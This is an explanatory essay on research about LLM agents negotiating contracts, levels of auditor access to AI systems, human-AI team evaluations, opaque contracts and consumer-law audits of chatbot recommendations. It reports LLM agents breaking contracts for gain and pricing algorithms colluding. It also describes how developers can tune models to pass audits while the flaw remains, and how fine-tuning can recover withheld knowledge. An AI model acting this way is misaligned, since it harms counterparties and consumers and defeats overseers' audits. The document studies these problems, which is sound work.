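More recent work tests agents built on large language models, which can negotiate contracts in ordinary language. In *CoopEval*, each agent designs and proposes a contract or a mediator that acts for the players. These two mechanisms sustained cooperation best among capable models. *CoopEval* also points out that transfers are often impossible in practice. For example, someone may be so attached to an object that they would lose far more by giving it away than the recipient would gain.

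In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents bargained over contracts in several forms, from formal terms to natural language. The agents performed poorly when their positions were asymmetric. The theorem assumes that agents can work out which contract is best for them, and these agents often could not.

Enforcement looks like the more serious gap. The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) broke contracts when doing so was to their advantage. Telling them not to, or giving them a reason to protect future dealings, made violations rarer but often substantially reduced the agents' gains. The agents also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule that makes concessions did. The theorem assumes that the payments happen, so these results do not contradict it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that signs, defects and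 then refuses to pay gets 5, as it would without a contract.

Perfect enforcement would not always be desirable either, because "socially optimal" refers only to the welfare of the agents in the game. Haupt and Narayanan cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learn to collude without any agreement. If two sellers' pricing agents could sign a binding contract, "cooperating" might mean keeping prices high, and the sellers' customers would have no say in the contract.

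## Checking AI systems: auditors' access, tests with people and consumer protection

Outside auditors of AI systems can often only send a system inputs and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors with such limited access will miss problems that better access would reveal. Haupt was the seventh of 21 authors and worked mainly on the background section, which distinguishes the kinds of access and describes the laws that rely on audits.

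### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run test questions and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Run stronger tests, study internal mechanisms and look for dormant abilities |
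| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Trace problems to their source and judge the developer's decisions |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while producing an answer. Gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples.

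Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can compare how it answers self-described liberals and conservatives, but her findings cover only the conversations she tried. With white-box access, she can also check whether a simple classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence that the model won't pander. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

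Developers often train a model to withhold harmful knowledge without removing it. A little fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out what is still there.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. For example, an auditor who knows that a developer collected ratings from an unrepresentative group can look for biases that group might have passed on. Internal test results show what the developer already knew and whether it acted on the findings.

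### Why outputs alone can mislead

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who samples 1,000 conversations at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. Auditors can do better by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, but then the result depends on how well they guess. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying flaw.

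In adversarial testing, auditors search for inputs that make a system fail. With only black-box access, they have to try an input, look at the output and try again. With access to gradients, they can see which changes bring the system closer to failure, and can find inputs that no person would think of. The advantage is smaller for language models than for image recognition, partly because text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective tests of language models still rely on human ingenuity.

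Outputs alone also don't show how a system's parts work together. A chatbot may refuse a request because the model has learned to refuse or because a separate filter blocks the answer. The two look the same from outside, but the filter offers no protection if someone obtains the model without it. Asking the chatbot why it refused isn't a reliable test, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

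A weak audit may be worse than none if it gives the public or a regulator false confidence. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, so readers can judge how much to trust a clean result.

### Keeping a developer's secrets

Developers worry that auditors with more access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards.

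A developer can let auditors run their analyses on its servers without letting them copy the model's weights. Auditors might write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run those tests on the real model and data. This takes careful design, because someone could reconstruct parts of a model from results that look harmless.

Physical safeguards include secure rooms at the developer's offices, where auditors can work with the model directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. For legal safeguards, the paper uses financial auditing as a model, with its confidentiality agreements, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. It says a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire the developer's staff.

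Finance also shows why access is not enough. Companies usually pay their own auditors and can shop around for a lenient one, so even an auditor with access to every model weight and document may go easy on a client.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Later in 2024, Sarah Cen, who also led the music-player experiment on strategic users, and Rohan Alur gave a more favourable account of black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access to the trained model, because other kinds of evidence may not show how that model behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who sees only the data can't know which one customers will get.

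Black-box tests also expose few secrets, cost relatively little to repeat and work on systems with different designs. Cen and Alur compare them with an audit of human recruiters, who might behave better because they know someone is watching. They argue that software will treat an auditor's query like any other.

That holds only if the auditor queries the same system that customers use and the developer hasn't tuned it to the test. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work. They also accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about the default level of access. They would start with black-box access and add more when the question requires it, and they think auditors often don't need to see the whole training process.

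Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test to decide how much more an auditor needs, and ask who has to prove what. Their example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Suppose a rule required equal selection rates, and a tool selected 30 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women. That gap could easily arise by chance, so an auditor who presumes the employer complies could not reject that presumption. The same gap in rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

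An employer with a biased tool would therefore benefit from releasing as little data as possible. If the auditor instead presumed that the tool was biased, the employer would have to produce enough evidence to show otherwise. In this example, the auditor needs more data rather than access to the tool's internals.

### What auditors could see by late 2026

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that all publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had been black-box, and that the auditors had received at most limited background information. The nonprofit evaluator METR had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only because the companies agreed.

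Access has since grown considerably. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. When the audit paper came out, three of Haupt's co-authors worked at Apollo Research.

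These arrangements resemble the on-site access that the 2024 paper proposed, and they weaken the objection that such access is too risky for a company to grant. They don't necessarily provide white-box access, since many people who work at an AI company never handle a model's weights. They also differ from bank examinations in an important way, because the companies invited these evaluators, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

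### Scoring a person and an AI system together

Even an auditor with full access to a model may learn little about what happens when someone relies on its answers. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more centaur evaluations, named after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In these evaluations, a person and an AI system solve a task together, and evaluators score their joint result.

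The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes what an evaluator has to specify: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the system can see and do, and how to score the outcome. It writes the result as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the performance of the team using model i, K is the computing budget, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting K to zero gives the score of the person working alone, and setting L to zero gives the score of the AI system working alone. The formula also lets evaluators estimate how much one more minute of the person's time would improve the result.

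Suppose people working alone choose a suitable insurance plan in 60 of 100 cases, the AI system alone in 75, and the two together in 70. An evaluator who compared only people with and without AI would report a gain of ten points, and would miss that the two together did five points worse than the system alone, perhaps because people overruled good advice. If the joint score were 85, the person and the system would each be adding something the other lacked.

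Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope that such tests will steer developers towards systems that help workers instead of replacing them. Developers try to improve whatever a benchmark measures, and most benchmarks measure what a model can do on its own. On the project page, Haupt writes that, as a result, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

It is hard to say how much benchmarks matter here. Employers who want to save on wages will pay for automation whatever researchers measure, and a company may need fewer workers if each gets more done with AI. The scoring rule could even encourage replacement. If using more human time lowers the score, a developer can improve it by building a system that needs less of the person's time. Evaluators who want to reward systems that help workers would also have to measure things like whether people learn from the system and can catch its mistakes.

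Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose a test that starts with real problems from open-source software projects. Participants would be assigned to work alone, with AI in real time, or with AI that works separately between exchanges. The AI system would also attempt the problems by itself. Evaluators would record how many problems each group solved, how quickly they solved them, and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session to see whether their own skills had improved.

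Kulveit and colleagues' argument overlaps with Haupt and Brynjolfsson's, but they focus less on keeping human labour valuable and more on encouraging abilities that solo tests tend to miss, such as asking a useful question. They cite earlier research in which the most accurate AI system did not make the best teammate, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong.

The coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (2025) has already compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of its 15 best performers, 12 said they relied on the AI for strategic help, and experts who studied the logs found that strong participants had worked out better approaches with it. This fits the idea that people and AI have complementary skills, though good programmers may simply be better at using AI.

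### What it costs to include people

Software can run through a set of test questions overnight, but people have to be recruited, trained and paid, and their results vary. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, evaluators would need about 250 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two systems. If each person used both systems, and the difference between their two scores had a standard deviation of only 10 points, just over 30 people would be enough. The evaluators would then need fresh tasks for each system and would have to vary the order in which people used them.

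Simulated participants would be cheaper than real ones, but they may not get tired, misread a screen or trust a confident answer as a person would. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated participants for early screening and keep real ones for systems close to deployment. They also point out that people vary in how well they work with AI, so a developer's system could look good only because its testers had more practice.

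For some tasks, a person adds nothing or makes the result worse. This will become more common as AI systems improve, and a test that always included a person could then understate what a system can do. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone for this reason, and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that needs them. A centaur evaluation with an AI-only condition would at least reveal the problem, as in the insurance example. It would not settle whether an employer should keep a person involved for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

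In mid-November 2026, more than a year after the position paper came out, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still described Haupt's own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared".

### Contracts that are true but vague

Haupt has worked for competition and consumer protection authorities, and Foresight Institute lists consumer protection among his research subjects. But he has published little on consumer protection law, and apparently no legal article on large language models. His academic paper closest to the topic is *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023), a work of economic theory about when a company gains by describing its terms vaguely.

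In their main example, a firm offers bonuses to employees who meet a target. It has two equal-sized divisions, and each dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in Division 0 as in Division 1, once taxes and administration are included. The firm can tell each division its own bonus, or it can truthfully tell everyone that half of them will get 0.25 and the other half 2, without revealing that everyone in Division 0 gets the lower bonus. The table shows the results, with employees' welfare calculated from the paper's formulas.

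| Announcement | Bonus in Division 0 | Bonus in Division 1 | Firm's payoff per employee | Welfare in Division 0 | Welfare in Division 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each division's own terms | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| One statement for everyone | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With the vague statement, people in Division 0 work harder for a smaller bonus than they would otherwise get. The firm gains because the prospect of a large bonus motivates everyone, but the firm pays it only where bonuses are cheap.

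Haupt and Hitzig solve such problems by plotting the firm's best payoff from a single statement against the make-up of its workforce. In this example the curve is

V(f) = ⅔ √((1 + 3f) / 3)

where f is the share of employees in Division 1. A straight line between the ends of the curve gives the payoff from telling each division its own terms. The curve bulges above that line, so vagueness pays for any mix of the two divisions. When they are equal in size, the best vague scheme yields 0.61, slightly more than the round numbers in the table. If the curve sagged below the line, the firm would choose to be transparent without any law requiring it.

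The example contains a small error. It treats effort as the probability of meeting the target, but effort in Division 1 comes to 1.15 under the transparent scheme. Capping it at 1 would reduce the firm's payoff under that scheme to 0.57, so vagueness would still be more profitable.

The result depends on employees taking the statement at face value and not working out who gets the larger bonus. It also depends on their attitude to risk, because vague terms add uncertainty and people who dislike uncertainty want more pay to accept it. Haupt and Hitzig show that the firm's gain from vagueness shrinks towards zero as employees become more risk-averse.

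In the model's example, a law requiring transparency would raise welfare in Division 0 but lower average welfare from 0.46 to 0.42. Haupt and Hitzig find a similar pattern when they apply the model to drivers for ride-hailing apps. A regulator may care less about the average than about people in one group working harder than they would if they knew their own bonus.

Haupt's other relevant publication is *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a short policy commentary written with four Stanford colleagues. The five welcome the US government's support for open models and for better ways to evaluate AI, but write that the plan lacks a clear federal commitment to protect people from harms such as fraud, discrimination and privacy violations. About a third of the plan's 103 actions don't name a lead agency. The commentary doesn't propose a legal standard for chatbots or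 give Haupt's views separately.

### When a chatbot's answer breaks the law

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) explains that under US consumer law, conduct is deceptive if it misleads, or is likely to mislead, a reasonable consumer about something material. Something is material, roughly, if it could affect the consumer's choice. A company can't always escape responsibility by adding a disclaimer. European Union law also prohibits misleading practices, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the law gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of illness, age or credulity.

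Germany applies much of this EU law through its rules on unfair competition. In May 2026 a German Higher Regional Court applied those rules to a chatbot's false statements. According to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), the court held that whoever uses a chatbot on their site bears the risk that it will make things up. MME thinks the principle may extend beyond unfair competition to other areas of law. The ruling may not settle what happens when a general-purpose chatbot recommends another company's product.

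### Auditing what chatbots recommend

Haupt's 2026 fellowship project deals with such recommendations. Stanford Impact Labs says he will work with a leading German consumer protection organisation, which it doesn't name, to build tools for auditing chatbots. They will examine how recommendations change with the wording of the question, the person asking and the type of product. The aim is to give consumer advocates and regulators evidence of whether chatbots favour certain companies or viewpoints.

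*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a separate audit of product recommendations, points out that a chatbot may name different products when someone repeats the same request. Variation alone therefore doesn't show favouritism. Suppose a chatbot recommends one insurer in 12 of 20 answers to one wording and in 8 of 20 answers to another. Chance could easily explain that difference, but it almost certainly could not explain a difference between 120 and 80 out of 200 answers.

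The number of queries grows quickly. Five wordings, four kinds of user and ten products make 200 combinations, and testing each one 50 times takes 10,000 queries. If the auditors then ran 200 separate comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold, they should expect about ten false alarms from a chatbot with no bias.

Auditors also have to test what consumers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* argues for testing chatbots through their websites, because shoppers don't usually use the programming interfaces that researchers find convenient. A chatbot may answer differently depending on which is used.

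With black-box access, auditors can show, for example, that a chatbot recommends a more expensive plan to older users. To find out why, they might need the training data, the company's instructions to the model, or its contracts with advertisers. A court or regulator would still have to decide whether the recommendation was likely to mislead those users about something that mattered to their choice.
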